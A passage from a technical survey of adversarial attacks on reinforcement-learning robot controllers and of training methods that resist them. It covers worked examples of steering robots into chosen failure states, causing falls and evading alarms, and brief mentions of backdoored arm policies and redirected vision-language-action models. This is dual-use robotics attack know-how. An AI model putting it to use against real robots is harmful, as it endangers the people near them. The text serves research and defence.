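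Planning for further attacks did more damage in every case, although the difference for the PPO-trained Hopper was smaller than the reported error. This attacker searches a learned value function by gradient descent instead of training an adversarial policy, but it solves the same decision process.

### Learning when to strike a humanoid

In *Keep on Going*, Zhang and colleagues gave an attacker on a simulated G1 humanoid the same choice as in the corridor. At each step the adversarial policy outputs a set of perturbations and a switch value of 0 or 1. The perturbations take effect only if the switch is 1, and each use subtracts λ from the attacker's reward. That reward is highest when the robot falls, tilts, rotates its body quickly or moves vertically.

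The attacker waited on flat ground, then struck a few times as the robot was about to climb a flight of stairs, and the robot fell. The attacker struck at a larger share of time steps on harder terrain, and more often during dancing than during simple walking. Raising λ from 0.001 to 10 greatly reduced how often it attacked.

A policy trained on randomized simulations succeeded 94.4 percent of the time under random perturbations, but the learned attacker, working within the same limits, reduced its success rate to zero. The attacker altered the robot's observations, controller gains and torques as well as its commands, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage altering the commands alone would do.

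Penalizing each attack also keeps the attacker's problem simple. With a fixed number of attempts, the best choice depends on how many are left, so the attacker's state has to include that number. In the corridor, one attempt gives a 0.30 chance of reaching the hazard. A second adds nothing, because using it in cell 2 at best returns the robot to cell 1 with no attempts left. A third raises the chance to 0.363. Similarly, when a budget B is spread over a window of steps, the adversarial policy's state has to include how much of B remains.

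### A game with one player left

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, had already used this reduction for a different threat, a hostile opponent. They studied simulated robots that compete in pairs, which is a two-player Markov game because the next state depends on both players' actions. Once the victim's policy is fixed, its action a_v becomes part of the transition rule:

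T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_v), where a_v is drawn from π_v(· | s)

The attacker, who controls a_α, is then the only player left.

The victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained with PPO for 20 million steps. It could play against the victim but not read its weights, and it received a reward only at the end of each game.

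In one game, a humanoid has to run past another to a finish line. A normal opponent stopped the runner in 47 percent of games, while the adversary stopped it in 86 percent. The adversary never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99 percent of games.

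The adversary had therefore won by showing the runner something it handled badly. An attacker who alters commands can't do this, so these win rates provide little evidence about action-space attacks. They do show that the training method can find serious weaknesses in a policy that had practised against many opponents. The method was less successful in sumo wrestling between humanoids, where an adversary that falls over loses. Its adversaries won 62 and 45 percent of games against two of the three victims, less than the best normal opponents.

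### The parallel with false observations

The same reduction works for attacks on observations. In the version by Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, the attacker's action is the false state ŝ that the victim sees:

P̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ_a π(a | ŝ) P(s′ | s, a)

An observation attacker can produce only commands that the victim would issue for some permitted observation, while a command attacker can produce any command within the budget, including ones the victim would never issue.

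*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains an observation attacker of this kind as a neural network, keeping the victim fixed while the attacker learns. Bai and colleagues show that the attacker's goal can come from human preferences instead of a formula. People compare pairs of short recordings of a robot and choose the behaviour they prefer, and a network learns a reward from their choices. A separate policy learns the desired behaviour from that reward, and the attacker learns to make the victim act like that policy.

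Because one framework covers all these attacks, McMahan and colleagues could compare them on the same task. Their victim crosses a 10-by-10 grid, loses 20 points each time it enters lava and earns 3 points on its best route. The attackers could intervene in only two areas of the grid. The best observation attack reduced the score to −100 and the best command attack to −160. Lee and colleagues had expected command attacks to be weaker. In the grid, however, the attacker could replace a command outright, so the victim could not counteract it within the two areas. With a small budget, observation attacks could be the more damaging kind.

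### Victims that learn or remember

If the victim keeps learning, π changes, and so does the attacker's environment. The attacker's state could in principle include the victim's weights, since a learning algorithm updates them by a fixed rule, but a network has far too many weights for this to be practical, and a black-box attacker can't see them. In 2020, Lee and colleagues expected that an adversarial policy would work poorly after its victim was substantially retrained.

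Gleave and colleagues tested this for hostile opponents. They trained the runner further against its adversary, whose win rate fell from 87 to about 10 percent. But when they froze the retrained runner and trained new adversaries against it, the new adversaries won at least as often as the original had. Retraining a victim can defeat an existing attack, but an attacker who can get a copy of the retrained victim can train a new adversary against it.

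If the victim never stops learning, the attacker needs another method, such as action poisoning. Liu and Lai (2021) designed a black-box version in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, though McMahan and colleagues note that no such method computes an optimal attack. An attacker probably doesn't need these methods against most robots. Gleave and colleagues point out that engineers normally validate a safety-critical model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults.

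Memory is easier to accommodate. Suppose the corridor robot switches itself off after being thrown back once. Interfering in cell 2 then achieves nothing, and the best chance of reaching the hazard falls from 0.38 to 0.30. An attacker who records only the cell number can't explain why the robot sometimes moves on from cell 1 and sometimes stays there. The process becomes Markov again if the state also records whether the robot has been thrown back.

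McMahan and colleagues show that this works for any victim that uses a limited amount of its past, though the attacker's problem grows with the number of possible histories. The G1's policy receives its own previous command as input, which an attacker on the control link can record. A recurrent network is harder to handle this way because a black-box attacker can't read its internal memory.

Gleave and colleagues' equation treats the victim's action as depending only on the present state, but most of their victims were recurrent networks, whose actions can also depend on earlier states. In a simulated penalty shootout between humanoids, their adversaries still beat the typical victim more often than normal opponents did. An attack can therefore succeed without exactly meeting the reduction's conditions, which guarantee that the attacker faces a proper decision process.

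### Partial views and imperfect copies

The proof by McMahan and colleagues assumes that the attacker sees the true state at every step. The attacker on the G1 nearly met this assumption, because it received everything the victim observed plus information available only in simulation, such as the body's exact speed. An intruder on a robot's motor bus would see much less.

With a partial view, the best attack may depend on everything the attacker has seen so far, though sometimes a simple record is enough. In the corridor, an attacker who can't see the robot but counts its steps can do as well as one who sees it, because the robot is always in cell 1 on odd-numbered steps and in cell 2 on even-numbered ones until the episode ends. The state of a walking robot on uneven ground is harder to predict.

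The victim computes its commands from its observations, so the commands also contain some information about the state. That may be why Lee and colleagues' attacker could work without seeing the observations. The attacker did better without them, but that must be a result of how it was trained, because an optimal attacker can always ignore information it doesn't need.

The copy the attacker practises on may also be wrong. Suppose interference in the real corridor works with probability 0.2 instead of 0.3, and each attempt carries a penalty of 0.05. The attacker has learned to interfere in both cells and expects a total of 0.272. The learned timing is still useful, but it gives only 0.131, about half the expected total. Interfering only in cell 1 would have given 0.150.

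An attacker without the victim's software can try to imitate it from recordings. For observation attacks, Pan and colleagues train a substitute on pairs of observations and outputs. In their example with a Q-learning victim, each output lists a Q-value for every possible action. A robot's control link normally carries only the chosen command, so the attacker learns much less about how the victim ranks the alternatives. Recordings of normal operation also contain few examples of a robot about to fall, which is when the attacker most needs the substitute to be accurate.

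Someone training an attacker in simulation faces the same gap between simulation and reality as the robot's designers, and could likewise vary the simulation during training. Zhang and colleagues tested their walking policies on a real G1 but ran the attacker only in simulation, so their results don't show whether the attacker's timing would carry over to a real robot.

### Training in advance or computing on the spot

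An attacker who uses an adversarial policy does most of the work before the attack. The table compares this approach with methods that compute or search for perturbations directly.

| Method | Work before the attack | Work in each control cycle | Access to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead gradient attack | Little | Simulate several steps and compute gradients | Network weights and a simulator |
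| Differential evolution | Up to 21 hours for Ant | None, as the rescaling is fixed | A copy to run in simulation |
| Adversarial policy | Millions of simulated steps | One pass through a network | A copy to run in simulation |

An adversarial policy about the size of the Booster T1's walking policy, running on similar hardware, would easily compute its perturbation between two commands. Gradient methods that don't look ahead can also be fast. Lee and colleagues say that computing perturbations online takes relatively little computation, and they see the need for the victim's weights as the larger obstacle.

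Researchers disagree about how much training an attacker needs. Gleave and colleagues trained theirs in less than 3 percent of the steps used to train their victims, and in about eight hours on four processor cores. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* cites earlier work to argue that training an attacker takes more samples than learning the original task. In their 2020 experiments, Lee and colleagues trained the victim and the attacker for 5 million steps each.

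Much of the difference comes from how long the victims trained. Gleave and colleagues' attackers trained for four times as many steps as Lee and colleagues' did, but their victims had trained for so long that the proportion was still small. The absolute numbers are more informative. At 50 commands a second, 5 million steps would take a physical robot nearly 28 hours and 20 million steps more than four and a half days, and the robot would fall many times. A simulator makes this much training practical, and the attacker has to do it only once for each version of the victim's policy. The same adversarial policy could then work on every robot of that model until the manufacturer changes the software.

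## Drawing an agent into a chosen failure state

An attacker who only wants to disrupt a robot's task can succeed in many ways, because almost any departure from the task lowers the reward. A targeted attack must bring the robot to one particular state, such as a collision with a certain machine or a stop in a forbidden area. This is harder because the victim's network usually contains no information about how to reach that state, and because the victim keeps correcting the errors the attack causes.

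Suppose a delivery robot is 3 metres west of its goal, and an attacker wants to steer it into a stairwell 3 metres north of the robot. The victim's value function falls as the robot gets farther from its goal, so an attacker who follows the gradient downhill pushes the robot west, and it never reaches the stairs. In their 2020 paper on targeted attacks, Lee and colleagues train a separate policy to do the steering, partly because the value function doesn't indicate how to reach a chosen state.

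An attack that only aims to reduce a robot's reward can also draw it into the attacker's chosen failure state if the designers trained the policy to avoid that failure. If they penalized stairwells in training, for example, the value function is low near the stairs, and an attacker who follows its gradient downward may steer the robot there. The same goes for a fall, which ends a simulated episode and all further reward.

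### How far a perturbation can move the robot

The effect of the victim's corrections is easiest to see on a robot that moves along a line. Let x be its position relative to its goal. At each step the victim commands a move of half the distance back, a = −0.5x, and the attacker adds δ:

x′ = x + a + δ

If the robot starts at its goal and δ is always 0.2, its positions are 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 and so on, approaching 0.4. At 0.4 the victim commands −0.2, which exactly cancels the perturbation, so the robot gets no farther however long the attack continues.

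More generally, if the victim commands a = −kx, with k between 0 and 1, an attacker with budget b can move the robot at most b/k from its goal. A larger k shortens that distance, but only up to a point. With k = 1.5, the victim overshoots its goal with every correction. A constant δ of 0.2 then moves the robot by only 0.13, but an attacker who alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 in time with the overshoot can swing it 0.4 to either side. An adversarial policy could learn this timing by trial and error.

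The limit disappears if the attacker can push harder than the victim can. Suppose the software caps the victim's command at 0.6 in either direction and δ is 0.7. The positions are then 0.7, 1.05, 1.225, 1.325 and 1.425. Beyond 1.2, the victim commands its maximum of −0.6, and the robot drifts 0.1 further per step indefinitely. Clipping the sum a + δ to the same range would shorten the first step but not stop the drift, because −0.6 + 0.7 is 0.1, which is within the range. The attacker can also hold the robot at a chosen point beyond 1.2 by lowering δ to 0.6 when the robot gets there.

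The example also suggests a shortcut for attacking a victim that takes its goal as an input. An attacker with a copy of the victim can give the copy a false goal g, subtract the victim's real command from the copy's command, and use the result as δ. In the example, a victim with goal g would command −0.5(x − g), which is its real command plus 0.5g. This matches the δ = 0.5g needed to hold the robot at g, provided g is within the uncapped range.

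Lee and colleagues write that querying the victim doesn't reveal which command is best for the attacker's goal. That is true of a victim with one built-in goal, but their victims drive to a new random goal each time, so an attacker might find the command by querying the victim with the attacker's goal in place of its own. Lee and colleagues don't test this shortcut, which would require the attacker to read the victim's observations as well as its commands.

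### The enchanting attack

The idea of leading an agent to a chosen state is older than these attacks on commands. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced the "enchanting attack", which alters observations. They tried it on agents that play five Atari video games from the screen image. It works as follows:

1. A neural network trained on video of the game predicts the image that a given series of actions would lead to.
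2. The attacker draws 2,000 random series of H actions, keeps the 400 whose predicted final image is closest to the target image, and draws new series that resemble those. After several rounds, the attacker picks the best series.
3. The attacker slightly alters the image the agent sees, so that the agent chooses the first action in the series.
4. The game moves on, and the attacker plans again from the new state.

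Step 2 assumes full control of the agent's actions, and step 3 provides that control. An attacker who can overwrite a robot's commands already has full control and needs only the plan from step 2. An attacker limited to a small δ has to account for the victim's corrections in the plan. An attacker who alters observations doesn't face this resistance, because the victim responds to the false image.

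With targets less than 40 steps ahead, the attack succeeded in more than 70 percent of trials in three of the five games. It did worse in the other two, where enemies appear at random and the network predicted less accurately. Lin and colleagues created each target by running the game forward with random actions, which made every target reachable but not necessarily harmful. When the target is only a few steps ahead, an agent may end up close to it even without an attack, since little on the screen has changed.

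### Steering a robot through its commands

Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2021), in *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the conference version of the 2020 paper, trained an adversarial policy to steer robots by altering their commands. Their attacker practises on a copy of the victim and its environment, and therefore needs no image prediction or explicit plan. At each step the attacker's reward is

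d_{t−1} − d_t − I

where d is the distance from the robot to the attacker's goal, and I is 1 if the robot is at the victim's own goal and 0 otherwise. When the robot reaches the attacker's goal, the reward is 1 instead. Over a whole approach, the distance terms add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so the attacker gains nothing by leading the robot in circles.

The reward doesn't depend on the size of δ. Lee and colleagues don't state a perturbation budget or say whether the software clips a + δ. This is a serious omission, because an attacker who can push harder than the victim faces a much easier problem. Their experiment can show that a learned attacker can steer a robot, but not how small its perturbations can be.

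The experiments used two simulated environments, Point-Goal and Car-Goal. In Point-Goal, a simple robot drives forwards or backwards and turns. In Car-Goal, the robot has two separately driven wheels and a third that rolls freely, which makes it harder to control. Each robot takes two command values between −1 and 1. The floor has two marked zones, one for the victim's goal and one for the attacker's, and a new random pair appears whenever the robot reaches either.

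Lee and colleagues trained victims from five random seeds in each environment, using PPO for 5 million steps, and then trained two kinds of attacker with the same algorithm and number of steps. Both kinds received the victim's commands and the distance to the attacker's goal, and one also received the victim's observations. They tested every attacker for ten episodes of 1,000 steps at each of three minimum distances between the goals. They report the results as "success rates", but the figures are the average number of goals reached per episode.

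| Environment | Minimum distance | Observations and commands: attacker's goals | Observations and commands: victim's goals | Commands only: attacker's goals | Commands only: victim's goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | 0.5 | 6.22 | 2.66 | 11.12 | 0.78 |
| Point-Goal | 1.0 | 5.88 | 2.32 | 11.28 | 0.50 |
| Point-Goal | 1.5 | 5.30 | 1.84 | 11.30 | 0.58 |
| Car-Goal | 0.5 | 1.46 | 3.62 | 5.46 | 4.74 |
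| Car-Goal | 1.0 | 1.52 | 3.12 | 5.20 | 4.54 |
| Car-Goal | 1.5 | 1.32 | 3.26 | 4.76 | 3.92 |

In Point-Goal, the commands-only attackers had almost complete control over which goal the robot reached. When the goals were closest together, 93 percent of those it reached were the attackers'. Lee and colleagues say that success generally falls as the goals move apart, but for these attackers it didn't. In Car-Goal, only slightly more than half of the goals reached were the commands-only attackers'. When Car-Goal attackers also read the observations, the robot reached few goals of either kind, so they seem to have disrupted its task without drawing it to their own goals.

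The results varied widely, with a spread of ±4.52 for the Point-Goal score of 11.12 and ±5.53 for the Car-Goal score of 5.46. Much of this variation probably comes from failed training runs. In Car-Goal, only two of the five commands-only attackers showed early signs of learning and went on to earn much higher rewards, so the average of 5.46 may combine two capable attackers with three that could hardly steer the robot.

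Lee and colleagues also don't report how often a robot enters the attacker's zone with no attack or under random perturbations. This omission hardly matters for the commands-only attackers in Point-Goal, whose victims almost never reached their own goals. But robots entering the zone by chance could account for part of the lower scores in Car-Goal.

### Why attackers who saw less did better

Since an optimal attacker can ignore information it doesn't need, the gap in the table must come from training. Lee and colleagues suggest that the commands already contain enough information and that the observations only add noise to training. In the example of the robot on a line, the attacker can work out x from the command alone, because a = −0.5x means that x = −2a.

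In Point-Goal, four of the five commands-only attackers reached high rewards, compared with two of the five that also read the observations. Both kinds can therefore learn, and with so few runs, the difference in how often they do could be luck. If both kinds were equally likely to learn, six successes in ten runs would be split at least this strongly in favour of the commands-only attackers about a quarter of the time.

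Another possible cause is that the attackers with more inputs had more to learn, but both kinds of attacker used the same small network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the same number of training steps. Longer training or a larger network would show whether the gap closes.

The commands-only attacker also knows more than the robot's commands. The reward formula takes the norm of the distance measure, which suggests that the measure is a vector giving direction as well as distance. Someone with access only to the robot's motor wiring would need a camera or the robot's own position estimate to get this information.

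### Victims that command their limits

Some of the Car-Goal attackers had much more trouble learning than others. To find out why, Lee and colleagues trained another 15 victims, each with its own attacker, and counted how often each victim's commands were saturated, meaning exactly −1 or 1. The more often a victim's commands were saturated, the lower its attacker's final reward.

The most obvious explanation is that a saturated command is hard to reverse. A δ of 0.8 turns a command of −0.3 into 0.5, which moves the robot the wrong way, but it turns a command of −1 into −0.2, which only slows the robot down. This protection works only while δ is smaller than the victim's largest command, since a δ of 2 would turn even −1 into 1. Saturated victims did resist, so the attackers probably didn't learn to use perturbations much larger than the victims' commands, even though no budget was stated.

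An attacker also learns less from saturated commands. Once the capped robot on a line commands −0.6, an attacker who reads only the commands knows that x is at least 1.2, but not its exact value. Lee and colleagues tested only this kind of attacker in this part of the study, so they can't separate this effect from the first one.

The attack's effect might also depend on whether δ is added before or after clipping. A PPO network can output a number outside the allowed range, such as −3. If the software adds a perturbation of 1.5 before clipping, the result is −1.5, which is clipped to −1, and the attack has no effect. The published pseudocode adds δ to the victim's command without showing a clipping step. On a real robot, an attacker who intervened after clipping would change the command from −1 to 0.5, so the out-of-range output would no longer protect the victim.

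A policy that keeps switching between its limits is close to an on-off controller. Lee and colleagues warn that the switching increases friction and fatigue and shortens the life of mechanical parts. Designers of real robots, including the Booster T1, often train their policies to avoid it.

On-off behaviour may also make a robot easier to attack through its sensors. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work that found that policies were more robust to observation attacks when their commands changed smoothly with their observations. A designer who wants protection from both action-space and observation attacks may have to compromise.

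### Fine-tuning the victim under attack

Lee and colleagues tried three ways of training victims to resist. Two started with an untrained victim, which either learned alongside an untrained attacker or practised against a trained one, and neither worked. The third, fine-tuning a trained victim while a trained attacker interfered with its commands, was partly successful. The table gives the average number of goals per episode for five victims at a minimum distance of 0.5. Lee and colleagues had picked victims that were already vulnerable.

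| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goals, under attack | 10.82 | 6.04 |
| Victim's goals, under attack | 0.96 | 5.72 |
| Victim's goals, no attack | 11.5 | 9.44 |

The attacker's score fell by 44 percent here and by about 50 percent when the goals were farther apart. But the victims reached 18 percent fewer goals when nobody attacked them.

The averages cover five victims, of which three learned to resist and two did not. Lee and colleagues suspect that strong perturbations left those two with only failed attempts to learn from. That could also explain why the untrained victims made no progress, since they couldn't yet drive. The three that succeeded issued commands at their limits much more often than before, so the fine-tuning seems to have pushed them towards on-off control and the wear it causes.

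New attackers trained against the three resistant victims also had difficulty learning, unlike the new adversaries that Gleave and colleagues trained against their retrained runner. This is only weak evidence that the three victims are safe, because the same training method had already worked poorly against several ordinary Car-Goal victims, and a better method might defeat the fine-tuned ones.

### From a marked zone to a real failure

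A marked zone in a simulator is a fair stand-in for a forbidden place, such as a road or a restricted part of a factory, because the robot can drive there normally and fails by arriving. But a real site might have walls, and the robot might have a separate safety system that stops it at the boundary. Either would make the attack harder than it was in Point-Goal.

Making a robot hit a person is harder, because the attacker has to bring the robot to the right place at the right time and the person may step aside. The zones in Lee and colleagues' experiments did not move until the robot reached one, and the robot could arrive at any time and at any speed.

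A fall can be easier to cause than either. Suppose x is now the tilt of a balancing robot, which grows by a fifth at each step if nothing corrects it:

x′ = 1.2x + a + δ

A victim that commands a = −0.7x halves the tilt at every step when there is no attack, just as the earlier victim halved its distance. Its command is again capped at 0.6. The robot on a line could withstand any constant δ up to 0.6, but this one falls with a constant δ of 0.45. Its tilt passes 3 after about 20 steps. It then keeps falling even if the attacker stops, because without any command the tilt would grow by more than 0.6 per step, which is more than the victim can cancel.

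An attacker may not need to choose a target state to cause such a failure. Salehi and Pattabiraman added biases to a simulated drone's commands without choosing one. They counted the drone as crashed if it tilted too far or left the permitted airspace. Without their defence, it crashed in 80 percent of missions when they altered its roll command, but in only 3 percent when they altered its thrust.

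Leading a humanoid to a chosen place would probably be much harder than making it fall, because the perturbations would have to turn the robot without knocking it over. Lee and colleagues' wheeled robots don't have to balance, so their results provide little evidence about this case.

### Targeted attacks on physical robots

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used altered commands to bring a physical robot with a learned policy to a state the attacker chose. In their brief review of action-space attacks in September 2026, Salehi and Pattabiraman described only one targeted attack, the 2021 attack by Lee and colleagues.

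*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions a more recent attacker that decides separately when and how to intervene, and uses a stored set of perturbations to cause chosen actions. Making the victim take a chosen action once is easier than bringing it to a chosen state, because the victim's next commands can undo the effect of a single action.

An older paper, *A Secure Robot Learning Framework for Cyber Attack Scheduling and Countermeasure* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), reports the closest hardware test of an attack on a robot's commands. The team trained an attacker in simulation to alter the speed and steering commands of a car-like robot, then used it on the real robot without retraining. The robot strayed from both paths it was trying to follow, a circle and a figure of eight. This shows that an attacker trained in simulation can work on a physical robot, at least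 a simple one.

However, the attacked controller was hand-written, and the attacker was rewarded for tracking error in any direction. Wu and colleagues also added a learned correction to the controller, which brought the robot back to its path under attack. A partly learned controller has therefore been tested against altered commands on hardware, but the attacker had trained only against the hand-written part.

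An attacker who alters the sensor readings as well as the commands can keep the victim from counteracting the attack. In *Perfectly Undetectable Reflection and Scaling False Data Injection Attacks via Affine Transformation*, Ueda and Kwon (2024) made a real TurtleBot 3, a small wheeled robot with a conventional controller, drive a mirrored or rescaled version of its path while the controller detected nothing unusual.

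Wang, Li and Shi (2025), in *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, altered only the commands of a simulated vehicle. They rewarded their attacker both for pushing the vehicle off its path and for avoiding an alarm, which detected 7 to 15 percent of the attacked steps. This attack wasn't targeted either, and they planned to test it on real vehicles but had not yet done so.

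Researchers have steered learned policies on physical robots by other routes:

- **Observations.** Fan and colleagues altered the encoded camera image and motion readings of a small wheeled robot run by a reinforcement learning policy. It left its track in 17 of 19 trials, compared with none of 20 without an attack and none of 5 with random perturbations.
- **Camera images.** In *ANNIE* (2025), a robot arm holding a knife pointed towards a nearby person and approached them in 4 of 10 trials. The attack altered recorded data, and the arm replayed the result, so the policy apparently had no chance to correct the movement.
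- **Training data.** *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes poisoned policies that made real arms carry out an attacker's movements, such as dropping a screw in mid-lift, when a certain object was in view. In the best case this worked in 10 of 10 trials.
- **Instructions.** *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports tests on a real tabletop arm in which the attacker changed only the written task.

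In the tests with altered observations, poisoned data and rewritten instructions, the policy itself issued the harmful commands, so the success rates don't show how well a learned policy on a real robot would counteract changes made to its commands after it issues them. Researchers could test this on Wu and colleagues' car-like robot by replacing the hand-written controller with a learned policy and using a marked spot on the ground as the attacker's goal.

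## Training policies to tolerate altered commands

Before a policy runs a real robot, engineers can let it practise with altered commands. It may then learn to keep further from edges, for example, or to correct a lean sooner. Researchers usually state the goal as a max-min problem:

max_π min_ν E[r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …], where ã_t = clip(a_t + δ_t) and ‖δ_t‖ ≤ b

Here ν is the rule by which the attacker chooses δ_t. For each policy π, the minimum gives the expected return against the most damaging attacker within the budget, and the designer wants the policy for which this worst case is highest. The designer commits to a policy first, and the attacker can then study it. If the max-min return is 70, no attacker within the budget can push the expected return of the policy that achieves it below 70. But the max-min return can be very low, in which case every policy performs poorly against its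 most damaging attacker.

Solving this problem exactly would require finding the best attacker for every policy the designer considers. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues proposed in 2017, approximates this by training two learners together. One controls the robot, and the other disturbs it with outside forces and gains whatever the first one loses. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) had the adversary alter the robot's commands instead, and proved some properties of this version.

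### Taking over or blending in

Tessler and colleagues defined two games between a policy that commands a and an adversary that prefers another command c:

- **Probabilistic action-robust process.** At each step the robot executes a with probability 1 − α and c with probability α.
- **Noisy action-robust process.** At every step the robot executes the blend (1 − α)a + αc.

They compare the first to a sudden push and the second to a constant force, such as extra weight. Blending the adversary's command c into the policy's command a with weight α adds a perturbation δ = α(c − a), so the largest possible perturbation depends on a. With α = 0.1 and commands between −1 and 1, the adversary can move a command of 0 by up to 0.1 in either direction. It can lower a command of 1 by up to 0.2 but can't raise it.

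In the takeover game, some optimal policy is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same command in the same state. The value of a state shows why:

V(s) = (1 − α) max_a Q(s, a) + α min_c Q(s, c)

Only one player acts at each step, so neither player's best command depends on what the other would have done. The policy can therefore pick the command with the highest Q and does not need to randomize. Q still accounts for the adversary because it includes the effect of later takeovers. As a result, a policy trained this way will assign a lower value to a path beside a drop than a standard policy would.

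In the blending game, both commands affect the same step, and a predictable policy can earn less than a random one. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a single-state example in which the reward is the square of the executed command. With α = 0.1, if the policy always commands 1, the adversary plays −1, the robot executes 0.8, and the reward is 0.64. If the policy instead chooses between 1 and −1 with equal probability, its average reward is 0.81 + 0.01c², where c is the adversary's command. This is at least 0.81 whatever the adversary does, because a command that lowers the reward for one of the policy's choices raises it for the other.

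This advantage depends on the adversary choosing c without seeing the coin toss. An attacker on the control link can usually read the command first, choose the opposite, and hold the reward to 0.64 every time. A deterministic policy does as well as any other against such an attacker.

### One number instead of a list of possible worlds

The takeover game is a special case of an older idea, the robust Markov decision process. This replaces the single transition rule P with a set of possible rules and asks for the policy that does best under the worst of them. A carmaker might include one rule for every weight a loaded car could have. In the takeover game, the set consists of all the rules

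(1 − α) P(s′ | s, a) + α P(s′ | s, c)

that result when the adversary picks some c for each state, with the rewards mixed in the same way. Tessler and colleagues show that the best policy for the game is also the best policy for the worst rule in this set.

An engineer only has to supply α, whereas listing plausible weights, frictions and motor strengths takes much more knowledge of the robot. But every rule in the set describes something that the robot's own commands could have caused, so the set excludes a shove to the torso that no motor can reproduce. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle every kind of worst case.

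### Results on simulated robots

For their experiments, they adapted DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, by training a second network as the adversary. They chose the settings on the one-legged Hopper and used them unchanged on other robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They trained each configuration five times with different random seeds and ran each final policy for 100 episodes.

On most of the robots, both games produced policies that earned more reward than ordinary DDPG, with or without disturbances. The takeover version did best on Hopper with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The blending version was often competitive, but small changes in its settings could drastically change its results. On a pole-balancing task, the takeover version did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings from Hopper may not have suited the task, or that the adversary was too strong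 for the policy to learn to balance.

The tests changed the robot's mass and, with some probability, replaced the policy's commands with random ones. Neither disturbance is a deliberate attack, and random perturbations do far less harm than optimized ones of the same size. These results therefore can't show how well the policies would withstand an attacker who alters commands on the control link.

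Another experiment tested whether the robot has to execute the altered commands during training. In one variant, the adversary influenced only the calculations that update the networks, while the robot executed the policy's own commands. The blending version kept nearly all of its improvement, but the takeover version lost its improvement.

### A lander that trained under constant attack

In *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained PPO policies on Lunar Lander against an optimized attack. Throughout the 15,000 training episodes, the myopic gradient attack of Lee and colleagues altered every command. Its budget was 1 per step, half the range of a thruster command, measured in the l1 norm for seven policies and in the l2 norm for seven others. In the table, a reward of 2.5 to 3 means the craft landed and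 switched off its engines, and a reward below 1 means it crashed or flew away.

| Training | Attack in the test | Reward without attack | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | l1 | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| Under l1 attack | l1 | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| Standard | l2 | 2.21 | 0.60 |
| Under l2 attack | l2 | 1.74 | 2.00 |

Training completely removed the damage from the attack. Both kinds of trained policy did better under attack than without it, probably because they had never flown undisturbed during training. The l2 attack was harder to learn to resist. Rewards levelled off after about 9,000 episodes instead of 4,500, and the policies flew worse without an attack. Tan and colleagues attribute this to l2 attacks spreading over both thrusters.

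These policies may not resist other attacks. The gradient attack doesn't use the reward and moves each command towards values to which the policy assigns low probability. A policy that trains against it for thousands of episodes could learn to adjust its probabilities so that the attack moves commands towards harmless values. Tan and colleagues left tests with other attacks to future work.

### A second critic in place of an attacker

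An adversary that learns alongside the policy needs its own practice in the simulator, and may turn out too weak or too strong. The method in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) does without one. An ordinary critic learns Q by moving its estimate towards

R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the policy's next command. The new method, optimal-adversary-aware policy iteration, adds a second critic, Q_adv, which moves towards

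R(s, a) + γ E[min_δ Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ)]

with no entry of δ larger than the budget b. (For a policy that draws its commands at random, the formal definition averages over a′ before taking the minimum.) This rule for updating the estimate is a Bellman operator with a minimum inside it. Each estimate assumes the worst perturbation at the next step, and the value it looks up there already assumes the worst perturbation at the step after that. Repeated updates therefore account for an attack that lasts to the end of the episode.

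Once Q_adv is accurate, the best attack is the δ that minimizes it. Training can find that δ with 15 to 20 gradient steps through the critic, without running the simulator. During training the robot executes its ordinary commands, as in the variant that worked for Tessler and colleagues' blending game. A possible weakness is that the robot rarely visits the states an attack would put it in, so Q_adv estimates their value from little data.

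The policy learns to raise a weighted sum of both critics:

ω Q(s, a) + (1 − ω) Q_adv(s, a + δ*)

where δ* is the worst perturbation of the present command. Suppose a robot can take a narrow ledge, worth 10 if nobody interferes and 0 under attack, or a detour, worth 8 and 7. With ω = 0.5 the ledge scores 5 and the detour 7.5. The robot takes the ledge only if ω is above 7/9, or about 0.78. The experiments used weights between 0.4 and 0.6. In a simulated maze, the standard policy ran close along the walls to save time, while the policy with the second critic kept its distance from them.

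The gradients from the two critics sometimes conflict. When they do, the TD3 version of the method removes from each gradient the part that works against the other. For example, if the gradient from Q is (1, 0) and the gradient from Q_adv is (−1, 1), their average is (0, 0.5), which does not improve Q. The correction changes them to (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and their new average, (0.25, 0.75), improves both Q and Q_adv. Without this step, Hopper's reward under an attack based on the ordinary Q-function fell from 2,554 to 1,025.

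### Results by robot and attack

The table compares results for standard training (given earlier), training with random noise on the commands, and training with the second critic. Commands ranged from −1 to 1, and the budget was 0.15 for Ant and 0.2 for the other robots. The "strongest attack" is the one that plans for further attacks. To carry it out, the team trained a separate Q_adv against each finished policy.

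| Robot and algorithm | No attack: standard | No attack: second critic | Strongest attack: standard | Strongest attack: noise training | Strongest attack: second critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
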